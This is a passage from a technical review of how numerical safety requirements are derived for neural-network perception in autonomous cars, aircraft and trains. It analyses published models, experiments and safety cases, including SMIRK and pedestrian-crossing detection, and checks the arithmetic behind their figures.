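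Like the earlier model, this one takes the frequency of dangerous situations from drone recordings of German motorways, here for speeds of 100 to 130 km/h, and uses a similar five-second test for danger. Such situations lasted about 4 seconds on average, with 18 seconds between them, so a car would meet about 160 an hour. The model assumes exponentially distributed durations, although Popov and colleagues concede that the recordings would fail a formal test of fit.

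They then varied the other quantities and calculated the chance of an accident in 9,100 hours, which is just over a year of non-stop driving:

| Quantity varied | Values | Chance of an accident in 9,100 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of overlooking a dangerous situation | 10⁻⁴ and 5×10⁻⁴ | Almost 2% and 8% |
| Time for which the car overlooks it | 0.8 to 3.2 seconds | No visible change |
| Chance of an accident while the car overlooks it | 10⁻⁵ to 5×10⁻⁵ | Just under 3% to 3.5% |
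| Chance of an accident although the car recognised the danger | 10⁻⁶ and 2×10⁻⁶ | Over 80% and almost 100% |
| Chance of a false alarm | Up to 1% | No visible change |

The fourth row is for failures of the safety monitor, the software that should keep the car safe once it has recognised a danger. These failures have the largest effect because the car recognises nearly all of the 1.5 million dangerous situations it meets in 9,100 hours. A monitor that fails once in a million times will probably fail at least once in those hours.

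The model can also be used to work back from a target accident rate to a requirement. Popov and colleagues take one severe accident in 100,000 hours as the benchmark for human drivers, which is equivalent to a 9% chance of a severe accident in 9,100 hours. With a perfect monitor, the car would meet this benchmark if it overlooked no more than about one dangerous situation in 2,000. They still call the 2% result modest because they compare it with human drivers' record of hundreds of millions of kilometres between deaths.

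Two of the findings depend on how the model was built. It uses a fixed probability that an overlooked situation leads to an accident, however long the car overlooks it. The duration could therefore hardly affect the result, so the second row is not evidence that long misses are as harmless as short ones.

The ranking of monitor failures above missed detections also depends on an assumed value, the chance that an overlooked situation leads to an accident, which the model sets at about one in 10,000. If the car overlooks one situation in 10,000, misses cause an accident in about one situation in 100 million, and a monitor that fails once in a million times causes about 90 times as many accidents. But if one overlooked situation in ten led to an accident, misses would cause ten times as many accidents as the monitor. Popov and colleagues recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis for deciding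 which quantities to measure carefully, and the chance of an accident after a miss is clearly one of them.

### From a confusion matrix to a probability of failure

Developers usually already have a confusion matrix, a table of how often a network gives each label to objects of each true class. In *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) use this matrix to replace the camera and the network with a random draw. At each step, the controller acts on a label drawn with the probabilities in the matrix. This makes the system a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current state and chance. A probabilistic model checker can then compute the probability that a safety property holds, without simulating individual drives.

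In their example, a car drives along a road of 65 cells and passes a pavement next to cell 57. The car must stop at cell 56 if there is a pedestrian on the pavement, and must not stop there otherwise. The network labels a pedestrian correctly in 10 of 15 cases, as some other object in 2, and as empty pavement in 3. The car can change its speed by only one cell per step. It slows down when it sees an object or a pedestrian and speeds up when it sees nothing.

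A car that starts at ten cells per step has to slow down at every one of ten steps to stop in time. The network must therefore report a pedestrian or an object nine times in a row and then a pedestrian:

(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 = 0.09

The paper prints 0.895, which has a misplaced decimal point. A car limited to one cell per step can stop immediately, so only one label matters and the car stops for 67% of pedestrians.

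Engineers can also reverse this calculation. Suppose the fast car must stop for 99% of pedestrians, and the network's only error is to report an empty pavement. The network has to be right in 99.9% of steps, because 0.999¹⁰ is 0.99, whereas the slow car's network needs to be right in only 99%. Raising a network's recall usually lowers its precision, however, so the car also stops more often for an empty pavement. Badithela and colleagues conclude that maximising either measure alone cannot satisfy all the requirements.

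Assuming independent draws is pessimistic in this example. If the network gave each pedestrian the same label throughout the approach, the fast car would stop for 67% of them instead of 9%. Persistent errors can be better than independent ones when a single error is enough to cause a failure, but they are worse when the system can tolerate a few misses, as with the taxiing aircraft's rule of six detections in twelve images. Engineers therefore need to look at the controller to tell which assumption is the cautious one.

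*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centre line. TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading from camera images. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and must not turn more than 35 degrees away from it. Păsăreanu and colleagues sorted the network's outputs into five positions and three headings and counted its errors on 11,108 images. The network got the heading right in 70% of the images. In 30% of the images where the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, the network reported that it was pointing left.

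Their published probabilities show how this leads to a failure. If the aircraft starts on the line, pointing straight ahead, the controller wrongly turns it right on the first move with probability 0.27. The controller then turns the aircraft right again, past the 35-degree limit, with probability 0.037. The chance of turning too far within two moves is therefore about 1%.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time check that rejects an image if the network's internal activity matches a pattern that accompanied earlier errors. The camera then takes another image, up to a set number of times. The check rejects 18% of images and raises heading accuracy on the rest by six percentage points, to 76%. The chance of turning too far within two moves falls by more than half, from 0.98% to 0.43%, a reduction that accuracy scores alone would not show.

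The absolute figures are less useful. With only three headings, two wrong turns in the same direction exceed 35 degrees, whereas a real controller could make smaller corrections. The check may also work less well in practice. If each new image had an independent 18% chance of rejection, ten rejections in a row would occur about three times in 100 million. But a second photograph of the same stretch of taxiway looks almost the same as the first, so the check may well reject it too.

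*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) computes the starting positions from which a vision-based taxiing system would leave the runway. From one of them, the network mistook a runway marking for the centre line and steered the aircraft off the runway. When the marking was covered with an artificial patch in the image, the aircraft reached its destination. A confusion matrix can hide such a failure because the errors would add only slightly to the average over all positions, even though they would recur for every aircraft that approached the marking in the same way.

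One remedy is to fit the error model to more detailed data, with a separate matrix for each place or kind of lighting, or a state that records whether the network misread the previous image. Both need more data, and the second needs labelled sequences rather than separate images. For one of the five positions, there are only 398 TaxiNet images, and dividing these among ten lighting conditions would leave about 40 each. Păsăreanu and colleagues could analyse 30 moves in under a tenth of a second using their best estimates, but when they included the statistical uncertainty, they couldn't get beyond four moves in two hours. They also assume that images in use come from the same distribution as the test images, which more detailed matrices would not guarantee.

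### Perception contracts

Another remedy is to require the system to be safe for every error within a bound, instead of assigning probabilities to errors. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) took this approach in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*. They designed controllers that stay safe despite limited measurement error, and used the approach to work out how much error a learned model may make. They tested it on a simulated Segway.

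A perception contract states such a bound explicitly. For each true state of the vehicle, it gives a set of estimates that the perception system may produce. It has to meet two conditions, which Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) set out in *Refining Perception Contracts*:

- Conformance: the real perception system's estimate always falls within the set.
- Correctness: the vehicle stays safe whichever estimate in the set the controller receives.

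If both conditions hold, the vehicle is safe. Engineers can check the second mathematically because they know the controller and the vehicle's dynamics. The first becomes the requirement on the learned component, and developers can test it without running the whole vehicle. A larger set makes conformance easier but correctness harder to prove. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) applied an earlier form of the method to a lane-following car.

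Li and colleagues applied it to a simulated aircraft that lands by camera from 2.3 kilometres out. The aircraft must stay inside a series of rectangles that shrink towards the runway. They learned the contract from 40,000 samples covering a range of light levels and sun angles. When they couldn't prove the landing safe, they removed the conditions in which perception was worst and learned a tighter contract for the rest. After 12 rounds, they could prove the landing safe under the remaining conditions.

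The result combines a requirement on the perception system with a restriction on the operational design domain. The restriction excludes many dim or very bright conditions, and a region of near-normal light in which sun glare hides the runway's features. In 30 simulated landings under the permitted conditions, the aircraft always stayed inside the rectangles. Under the excluded conditions, it left them in 8 landings out of 10. The difference was even clearer in a similar analysis of a racing drone, which had no failures in 20 flights under the permitted conditions and 19 failures in 20 flights outside them.

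However, the safety proof requires every estimate to fall within the contract, and Li and colleagues aimed for only 90% conformance for the aircraft and 70% for the drone. In the 30 landings, 98.6% of the estimates fell within the contract and about 14 per landing fell outside it, so the proof didn't strictly apply to a typical landing. The aircraft landed safely all 30 times, which suggests that it can tolerate occasional violations, but 30 successes are consistent with a failure rate of almost 10%.

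More data can reduce uncertainty about conformance, but slowly. Li and colleagues needed about 34,500 samples to be 99.9% confident that the true conformance was no more than one percentage point below the measured value. By the same formula, narrowing that margin to a tenth of a point would take 3.5 million samples. No number of samples could establish 100% conformance, and the estimate is valid only while operating conditions match those sampled.

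Worst-case bounds are also better suited to measurement errors than to missed objects. If a contract allows the detector to miss a pedestrian in any image, the worst case is a miss in every image. The car could then be safe only by treating every apparently empty road as if a pedestrian were on it. To avoid this, the contract would have to limit the number of consecutive misses, and developers would need evidence that the network stays within that limit.

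### Correcting errors while the vehicle drives

Later work uses contracts during operation. The vehicle then has only an estimate of its true state, so it needs an inverse contract, which gives the set of true states that could have produced that estimate. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) learns these sets from data and uses them to land a small drone safely on a pad. Without them, the drone had failed to land safely.

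Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tested a program that finds the most dangerous state that could have produced the current estimate and makes the controller act as if the car were in that state. They simulated a car that follows its lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, in 54 scenarios combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. The car was safe in every scenario with perfect perception, but only in the nine with clear skies when it used learned perception.

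The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe, and in these the car took only 2.8% longer than with perfect perception. In the other 12, the true state had fallen outside the learned set, which contained the true state for 91.2% of the test data. Sorting the results by steering controller shows how much the tolerable error depends on the rest of the vehicle:

| Steering controller | Unsafe without correction | Still unsafe with correction |
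| --- | --- | --- |
| Pure pursuit, which aims at a point ahead | 15 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Stanley, which uses heading and distance from the lane centre | 15 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Every row used the same networks, correction, roads and weather. An engineer would have accepted the learned sets after testing only the third controller, but rejected them after testing only the first. All three controllers kept the car safe with perfect perception, so a test without injected errors would not have distinguished them.

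### Training a detector on the risk of its errors

If engineers know how dangerous each error is in each situation, they can use that knowledge to train the detector as well as to judge it. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) define a risk function that gives the expected future cost of making a particular error in a particular state. They compute it by fixing the controller, assuming a model of later errors, and working out the consequences. Because the assumed model may be wrong, they can average the cost over only the worst outcomes instead of all of them.

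Corso and colleagues first illustrate this with a motor that balances an upright pendulum, using a network that estimates the pendulum's angle from camera images. Suppose the pendulum leans 0.2 radians to one side. If the network estimates 0.4, the motor still pushes the pendulum back towards the vertical. If it estimates 0, the motor does nothing and the pendulum keeps falling. The two errors are equally large, so ordinary training penalises them equally, but the second is much riskier. After they added the risk to the training penalty, the pendulum stayed up for an average of 492 time steps out of 500, compared with 234 before.

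The main test used a camera system that detects other aircraft so that its own aircraft can climb or descend to avoid them. In this test, the risk function also determined which training images to generate. Missing an aircraft matters most when there is just enough time left to avoid it. Once a collision is inevitable, detection makes no difference, so images of those situations are of little use for training.

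Corso and colleagues tested the detectors in 1,000 simulated encounters, each of which would have led to a near mid-air collision (within 100 metres horizontally and 50 metres vertically) without avoiding action. Changing the training penalty alone helped slightly. Choosing the training images by risk reduced near collisions by 33%, and doing both reduced them by 37%. Most of the benefit came from choosing the images by risk, which developers can do without changing how the network learns.

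A 37% reduction means that the original detector caused 1.6 times as many near collisions as the improved one. This is a worthwhile gain from training alone, but it is small when a detector's performance can differ from a risk target by a factor of ten or more. The risk function also doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, and Corso and colleagues state that their method doesn't guarantee safety. The method assumes that each error depends only on the current state, so it doesn't yet cover perception systems that filter their estimates over time, such as trackers.

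## Experiments that take human vision as the standard

Simulations and contracts show how much error a vehicle tolerates, but engineers still need a risk target to decide how often it may fail. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) avoids the need for one by using human vision as the standard. If frost on a lens doesn't stop people from recognising a car, it shouldn't stop the network either. Human accident rates set a target for the whole vehicle, but this standard applies directly to the component, so engineers don't have to estimate how many encounters an hour brings or how often a miss ends in a collision.

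### How much degradation people tolerate

Hu and colleagues began with CV-HAZOP, a checklist of 1,470 things that can go wrong in computer vision, and kept the 954 that a change to a single image can represent. They then chose eight software functions that produce such changes, including blur, frost, noise and altered brightness.

To measure how badly a function degrades an image, Hu and colleagues used visual information fidelity, a formula that estimates how much of the original's visible information survives. Subtracting the result from 1 gives a scale from 0 (no visible harm) to 1 (no visible information left). The software's own settings are a poor measure because the same increase in brightness makes a car easier to see in a dark photograph but can hide it in a pale one.

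About 2,000 people took part through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They saw each image for 0.2 seconds and chose "car" or "not car". For each of the eight degradations, five people judged each of 1,000 degraded photographs and another five judged each original, which gave 80,000 answers. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

Hu and colleagues sorted the answers by degree of degradation and found the points at which people's performance dropped significantly. These points are the thresholds in two kinds of requirement:

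- Correctness preservation: up to the point where people become less accurate, the network must be at least as accurate on degraded images as on the originals.
- Prediction preservation: up to the point where people start to change their answers, the network must keep its own answers as often as it does when the degradation is barely visible. Developers can check this without labelled images.

| Degradation | People become less accurate at | People change their answers at |
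| --- | --- | --- |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shifted colour channels | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

(The paper's text gives 0.80 and 0.86 for brightness.)

The thresholds hold only for images similar to those in the experiment. With a second set of much smaller pictures, the threshold for JPEG compression fell from 0.94 to 0.60, so a carmaker would have to repeat the experiment with images from its own cameras. The thresholds also depend on the number of participants. With fewer participants, a drop in accuracy becomes statistically significant only at a higher level of degradation, which raises the threshold and makes the requirement stricter.

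### How networks compared

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. On ordinary photographs, the classifiers lost only 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points of accuracy within the range that people tolerate. On the smaller pictures, the worst lost 8 points.

The size of these losses is more informative than the failures, because the test was nearly impossible to pass. One standard network, ResNet50, correctly classified 99.5% of the original images and 99.1% of the noisy ones. Given the uncertainty that Hu and colleagues report for this comparison, a network would have to be a full percentage point more accurate on noisy images than on clean ones to pass, but ResNet50's accuracy on clean images leaves room for a gain of only half a point.

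The requirement is also relative, so a poor network can meet it. In an illustration in the paper, ResNet50 recognises one car in three both before and after a change in brightness, which satisfies correctness preservation.

Two years later, most of the same group replaced the thresholds with curves showing how accuracy declines from the intact image to total degradation (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*). They tested 14 kinds of degradation on 7,718 people, who now chose among 16 categories. One of their scores gives the share of human performance that a network matches across the whole range of degradation. If people average 80% and the network falls short of them by an average of 20 points, the score is 0.75.

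None of the 21 networks matched human accuracy over the whole range, and the gap was largest for blur. A few did slightly better than people on badly degraded images. All 21 were available by early 2024, so newer ones may come closer.

Further training on about 12,000 degraded images raised a standard network's score for glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, from 0.57 to 0.77. But the training images had the same kind of degradation as the test images, so the result doesn't show that the network would handle a kind that nobody had simulated.

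Shen and colleagues also found that people and networks can respond differently to the same degradations. People did equally well with Gaussian and uniform noise, which look alike to them. When the noise was heavy, the networks did better with uniform than with Gaussian noise. One experiment on people can therefore provide the threshold for several degradations that people see as similar, but developers have to test the network on each one.

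### Train drivers and orange cubes

Measured human performance could become part of the approval process for driverless trains. European rules let an applicant show that a new railway system's risk is acceptable by comparing the system with a similar one already proven in use. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, argue that the human driver can serve as that reference system. The new system and the reference must have similar functions and interfaces. Experts generally accept that an ordinary colour camera is similar to the eye, but a system with other sensors needs a further argument.

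The measurements come from a project commissioned by the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research and reported in *Funktionale Anforderungen an Sensorik und Logik einer ATO-Einheit* (Milius, Cogan and colleagues, 2025). Forty-three train drivers each operated one of two simulators. Bright orange or duller brown cubes, 90 or 180 cm wide, appeared on or beside the track about 800 metres ahead. The drivers had to sound the horn as soon as they saw one.

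The table shows the average (geometric mean) reaction times and, calculated from them, how far the train still was from the cube.

| Cube | 40 km/h | 100 km/h | 160 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 180 cm, orange | 4.1 s, 754 m | 2.5 s, 730 m | 1.2 s, 748 m |
| 180 cm, brown | 7.2 s, 720 m | 3.0 s, 717 m | 1.5 s, 732 m |
| 90 cm, orange | 11.8 s, 668 m | 4.1 s, 688 m | 3.0 s, 665 m |
| 90 cm, brown | 13.7 s, 648 m | 5.9 s, 637 m | 3.2 s, 660 m |

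Drivers took about four times as long to react at 40 km/h as at 160 km/h, but their distance from the cube when they reacted hardly changed. They probably reacted once the cube looked large enough, and a slow train takes longer to get that close. A requirement based on these data should therefore specify a distance. If an engineer applied the 13.7 seconds measured at 40 km/h to a train travelling at 160 km/h, the train could cover 609 of the 800 metres before the system had to react.

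The distances depend on the equipment. Under the same conditions, reaction times were 67% to 78% longer in one simulator than in the other, probably in large part because the cubes appeared smaller on its screen. Outdoor tests give much shorter distances. Tagiew and Balaji list a median of 240 metres for a person in daylight in German field experiments and an average of 323 metres for an adult-sized dummy in Russian ones. Milius and colleagues built a tool that predicts reaction times for untested sizes and speeds, but they advise using it mainly for demonstration and not as a general basis for technical requirements.

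The largest gap in the data is the miss rate. Tagiew and Balaji point out that neither the project report nor the cleaned data gives the number of cubes that drivers never noticed. The experimental design implies 756 cube appearances, and the published dataset has 711 reactions. Drivers therefore missed at most 45 cubes (6%), and probably fewer, because technical faults account for some of the missing records.

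The experiment was too small to set a strict limit. Even with no misses in 711 independent trials, the true miss rate could be as high as 0.4% (at 95% confidence), which is 20 times the 0.02% that Pai allows for missed No Entry signs. Repeated trials with the same 43 drivers also provide less information than independent ones.

The data contain no false-alarm rate either. Milius and colleagues discarded every horn signal given when no cube was present, because drivers also sound the horn in normal operation. An automatic system needs a limit on false alarms, and *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) notes that they must be much rarer than misses because the track is nearly always clear.

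### What matching human vision achieves

Detecting objects in these experiments is harder than at work in some ways and easier in others. A driver can usually look at an object for longer than 0.2 seconds and watch it move, so Hu and colleagues' thresholds probably underestimate what drivers can see. But the participants knew they had to look for something. In the train simulators, a cube appeared every few minutes, whereas a real driver may go years without meeting an obstacle.

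Attention affected the results even in the simulator. In six of the slowest reactions, the driver was looking at the console when the cube appeared. A camera can't be distracted, so engineers have to decide whether it should match an attentive driver or an average one. The attentive driver seems the better choice, because allowing for distraction would permit a camera to miss objects that an attentive driver would see.

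A single average is also a poor summary of the human standard. The *Mainline* paper reports that the distribution of detection distances is much steeper for computer vision than for people. A camera system and a driver with the same median distance could therefore perform very differently on the hardest obstacles, so a requirement should cover those obstacles separately.

Even a system that fully matched a driver would often fail to prevent a collision. At 160 km/h, a train that slows at 1 metre per second squared needs 988 metres to stop. If the driver spots a small brown cube 660 metres away and brakes at once, the train still hits it at about 90 km/h. Tagiew and Balaji cite accident data from an unnamed European region, where drivers could avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility and 12% in all conditions.

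Matching the driver's vision may still be enough for approval, because European rules allow the existing level of safety as the standard. It would roughly preserve the present risk if the rest of the system also did as well as the driver. That condition is harder to meet on the road, where a person who can't see well in fog may slow down, and a car that saw equally well but kept its speed would be more dangerous.

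Still images also leave out much of what matters for the hazard. Hu and colleagues excluded the checklist entries that involve time, so their requirements don't limit how many images in a row a network may miss. Comparing degraded images with originals also hides errors that occur in both. If a network fails to recognise an unusual vehicle in clear daylight and again in frost, its accuracy hasn't dropped, although a person would have seen the vehicle both times.

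Hu and colleagues present human performance as a minimum and plan to use their requirements as evidence in a safety case for the whole system. Hawkins and colleagues similarly suggest that the required rates of true and false positives in cancer screening should take into account both human experts' performance and how closely someone checks the system's output.

Human-referenced requirements complement a risk budget because each rules out some networks that satisfy the other. A network that misses 10% of No Entry signs far exceeds Pai's budget of 0.02%, but it satisfies the human-referenced requirement of correctness preservation if it misses the same signs in clear and frosty images. Suppose another network detects every sign in clear images and none in frosty ones, and frost affects one encounter in 10,000. It misses only 0.01% of signs, which is within the budget, but it fails correctness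 preservation.

Engineers would also have good reason to reject the second network, because at an airport with ten times as much frost, it would miss five times as many signs as the budget allows. The human-referenced requirement doesn't depend on how often frost occurs, which is useful when nobody knows the operational profile well.

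## Worked safety cases and where their numbers came from

Engineers who need a requirement for a new detector can also look at the requirements earlier teams set. They can find these in a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Three research teams have published safety cases detailed enough for a reader to trace where the numbers came from. The cases cover pedestrian detection at crossings, emergency braking in a simulator, and lane detection on a motorway.

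Each number in these safety cases is derived, inherited or chosen. Engineers calculate a derived number from stated assumptions, so a reader can repeat the calculation. They take an inherited number from earlier work on another system. They set a chosen number by judgement, often with a reason that supports the general idea but not the exact value.

### A pedestrian crossing in Britain

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, consider a car that drives itself through a British town in daylight and must stop if a pedestrian is using a crossing. Its camera takes 30 images a second, and a neural network draws boxes around the pedestrians. They set three numerical requirements:

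- The component must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing from 50 metres away, the requirement that AMLAS later used as an example.
- It must not miss a pedestrian in more than one in five frames.
- It must place each pedestrian within 50 cm of their actual position.

The 50 metres given by Gauerhof and colleagues does not follow from their braking rate. They say that a car travelling at 60 km/h on a damp road loses about 20 km/h per second in comfortable braking, and so needs around 50 metres to stop. At that rate, the car would stop in three seconds and cover only 25 metres, because its average speed would be 30 km/h. The 50 metres may come from multiplying the initial speed by the braking time, which gives the distance the car would cover without slowing down.

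The car also needs time to confirm the pedestrian and apply the brakes, and at 60 km/h the other 25 metres provide 1.5 seconds for this. Alternatively, the car could brake half as hard and use the whole 50 metres, with no time for processing. Gauerhof and colleagues state neither allowance, but the choice between them changes the range needed at other speeds. At 80 km/h, keeping the 1.5 seconds gives a range of 78 metres, while braking half as hard gives 89.

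The number in the one-in-five rule was chosen. The car's computer may be too slow to find every object in every frame, and the next component in the system ignores changes that last a single frame. These are good reasons to tolerate isolated misses, but they would support one in four or one in ten just as well. The wording also doesn't specify whether the rule applies to every run of five frames or only on average. If it applies on average, the detector may miss a pedestrian in nine successive frames out of 45, during which the car travels 5 metres. If it applies to every run of five, two successive misses break it.

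The 50 cm limit is based on an assessment that it leaves a sufficient safety margin, but the paper does not describe that assessment. However, the system treats only people within one metre of the crossing as intending to cross. An error within the limit could therefore place someone standing 60 cm from the crossing outside that zone, and the car would not stop for them.

Gauerhof and colleagues then tested a network on JAAD, a public dataset of recorded traffic. They used the log-average miss rate, which averages the miss rate over settings from few false positives to many. The rate was 29.03% for all pedestrians taller than 50 pixels and 46.78% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. Pedestrians who look small in an image are usually far away, so the higher rate is probably more relevant to a requirement that applies at 50 metres.

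The team could not check the one-in-five rule because they had no processing pipeline to produce the evidence, although the dataset's labels follow each person from frame to frame. The network would probably have failed, since the rule allows misses in at most 20% of frames. They could not test the 50-metre range properly either, because most pedestrians in the dataset are very close to the car. The data also contain no British pelican crossings, no fog and nobody running.

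Pai says the rationale in this case clarifies its choice of metrics and values, which is fair for the metrics. But only one of the three values, 50 metres, comes with a calculation, and that calculation gives 25 metres. The requirements were still useful, because comparing the dataset with them showed that it was unsuitable for this car, which a good overall score could have hidden.

### Emergency braking in a simulator

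*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) reused several of these requirements so that researchers could compare the two systems. SMIRK is an open-source emergency braking system that runs in a car simulator. Its radar tracks objects, and when one is less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network then rejects images unlike the training data, so that the car does not brake for a traffic cone. SMIRK's operational design domain is a rural road in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h.

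| Requirement | Source | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check for a pedestrian when a collision is less than 4 seconds away | An earlier braking system, then a comparison with braking distances | Inherited |
| Recognise pedestrians within 80 m | Not stated, but matches 4 seconds at 70 km/h | Derived |
| Accuracy of 93% within 80 m | An example in AMLAS | Inherited |
| False negative rate of at most 7% within 50 m | Inspired by an earlier study, and equal to 100% minus 93% | Inherited |
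| At most 0.001 false positives per image | Inspired by the same earlier study | Inherited |
| At most one miss in five images, in 99% of sequences | The crossing case, with the 99% added | Inherited, then chosen |
| Position within 50 cm | The crossing case | Inherited |
| At least 10 images a second | A faster rate would barely shorten the stopping distance | Chosen |

A car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in four seconds, which accounts for the 80 metres if the pedestrian is standing still or crossing. But SMIRK's design domain also includes people running at up to 15 km/h. Someone running towards the car at that speed is 94 metres away four seconds before the collision, so the 80-metre requirements do not cover the start of those four seconds.

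SMIRK reused the one-in-five rule, but its five frames cover a longer time. In the crossing case, five frames last a sixth of a second, and the car travels less than 3 metres. SMIRK's camera takes ten images a second, so five frames last half a second, in which a car at 70 km/h travels almost 10 metres. The original rule relied on a later component ignoring single-frame changes. An engineer would have to check whether that still holds when each frame lasts three times as long.

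The 93% figure has the weakest support. It comes from AMLAS, which gives it only as an illustration and cites the crossing case for it, but the crossing case doesn't contain it. Borg and colleagues checked the threshold in a feasibility analysis and again during system testing.

A feasibility analysis can show that a network can reach 93%, but the safety case also needs evidence that 93% is enough. If the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared, it has about 26 images in which to find the pedestrian, and SMIRK brakes after a single accepted detection. If misses were independent, a network that missed the pedestrian in half of all images would fail in one encounter in 67 million. But a network that met the 93% requirement could fail to brake for seven pedestrians in a hundred if its misses lasted for the whole encounter. The 93% requirement could therefore be much stricter than necessary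 or much too lenient.

The system tests do not settle the question either, because the network tested performed far better than required. It found the pedestrian in the first possible image in all 25 scenarios, so the tests do not show how a network that only just reaches 93% would perform.

### What SMIRK's verification found

Engineers who had not developed the network tested it on 208,884 simulated images. The table compares the network with and without the filter that rejects unfamiliar images.

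| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.001 | 0.0021 | 0.00015 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

To calculate the accuracy in the first row, Borg and colleagues divided the number of correct detections by the total number of images, including those with no pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%.

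The filter was necessary because the network alone produced twice the permitted number of false positives on new data, even though the developers had set its confidence threshold to meet the limit with a margin on their development data. The filter brought false positives within the limit but caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres.

About 92% of the additional misses were of one simulated figure, a male construction worker. The training data contained no construction workers, so the filter probably rejected him for the same reason it rejected cones. Each of the three figures in the verification data appears within 50 metres in roughly 29,000 images, so the system missed the worker in about 9% of his images. That is above the 7% limit, although the average for all figures is well below it. Borg and colleagues checked the requirements separately for children, whom they considered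 the most difficult group, but not for the construction worker.

SMIRK also never reconsiders an object that the filter has rejected, so wrongly rejecting pedestrians in 3% of images could mean that the car ignores about 3% of pedestrians altogether. This applies mainly when the first check happens within 50 metres, either because the car is travelling at less than 45 km/h or because the pedestrian appears late.

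The requirement for sequences of five images is inconsistent. The written requirement is that 99% of sequences contain at most one miss, but the table of test results allows 3% to contain more. The journal version has the same discrepancy. With the filter, 2.3% of sequences had two or more misses, so SMIRK meets the 3% limit in the table but not the 1% limit in the written requirement.

Occluded pedestrians had the lowest recall of any group, at 0.84 for the network alone and 0.78 with the filter. Borg and colleagues count pedestrians as occluded when their box touches the edge of the image because they are entering or leaving the camera's view. The system missed 22% of them, three times the overall limit, but they make up only 0.5% of the images and hardly affect the average. They still matter for safety because a person who enters the view close to the car leaves it the least time to brake.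 One of SMIRK's robustness requirements is that the component perform as required in every situation within the design domain, but Borg and colleagues describe the result as expected and record it in a log of known errors.

Two of the 25 system tests with pedestrians ended in a collision, although SMIRK sent the braking command as early as any detector could have. In one, a pedestrian started 15 metres from a car travelling at 11 metres per second, and the car had slowed to 3.1 when it hit them. In the other, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car hit them at 15.99.

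The second result is odd, because the car had about a second to brake. Braking as hard as the car in the first collision would have slowed it by at least 4 metres per second. A delay between the command and the brakes could explain the difference, but no requirement on the detector covers such a delay. Both tests still counted as passes because the criterion was that SMIRK begin braking.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated scenes contained only what someone had added, so the network's data included very few kinds of object other than pedestrians. Every pedestrian also had the same radar signature. The researchers do not know how far the safety case would apply to a real vehicle, but they expect the requirements to change less than the data and the deployment.

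### Lane centring on a motorway

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) starts from a risk target for how often the car may fail, which the crossing and SMIRK cases never state. The car keeps to the centre of its lane on a US highway at 31 metres per second. A neural network finds the lane markings, a tracker estimates the car's sideways position, and a controller steers.

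| Number | Source | Can a reader reproduce it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for the whole function | The risk budget in the paper that introduced responsibility-sensitive safety | No |
| 4.7×10⁻⁹ per hour for perception | A study of component failure rates | No |
| Position error above 0.66 m for at most 143 frames | Lane width, car width and road curvature for the 0.66 m; none given for the 143 | No |
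| At most 0.94 seconds without new detections | None given | Possibly |
| Error rate of at most 0.027 per frame | A model in which errors grow over time | Yes, but the model is faulty |
| Accuracy of at least 0.889 | Judgement | No |
| No detection in at most 0.798 of frames | None given | Yes |
| Recall above 0.910 and precision above 0.995 | A search through combinations of errors | No |

The 0.94 seconds match the time a car would need to move 0.66 metres sideways if it accelerated at 3 metres per second squared for half the time and then slowed at the same rate. The paper gives both inputs but not the calculation, so the match could be a coincidence. A related requirement sets the limit at 94 frames, which implies 100 frames a second.

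The conversion from hours to frames is harder to follow. Shahbeigi and colleagues require the probability of failure over 143 frames to stay below 6×10⁻¹⁰. At 100 images a second, an hour contains about 2,500 separate sequences of that length. If each had that probability of failure, perception would fail 1.5×10⁻⁶ times an hour, about 300 times the allowed rate.

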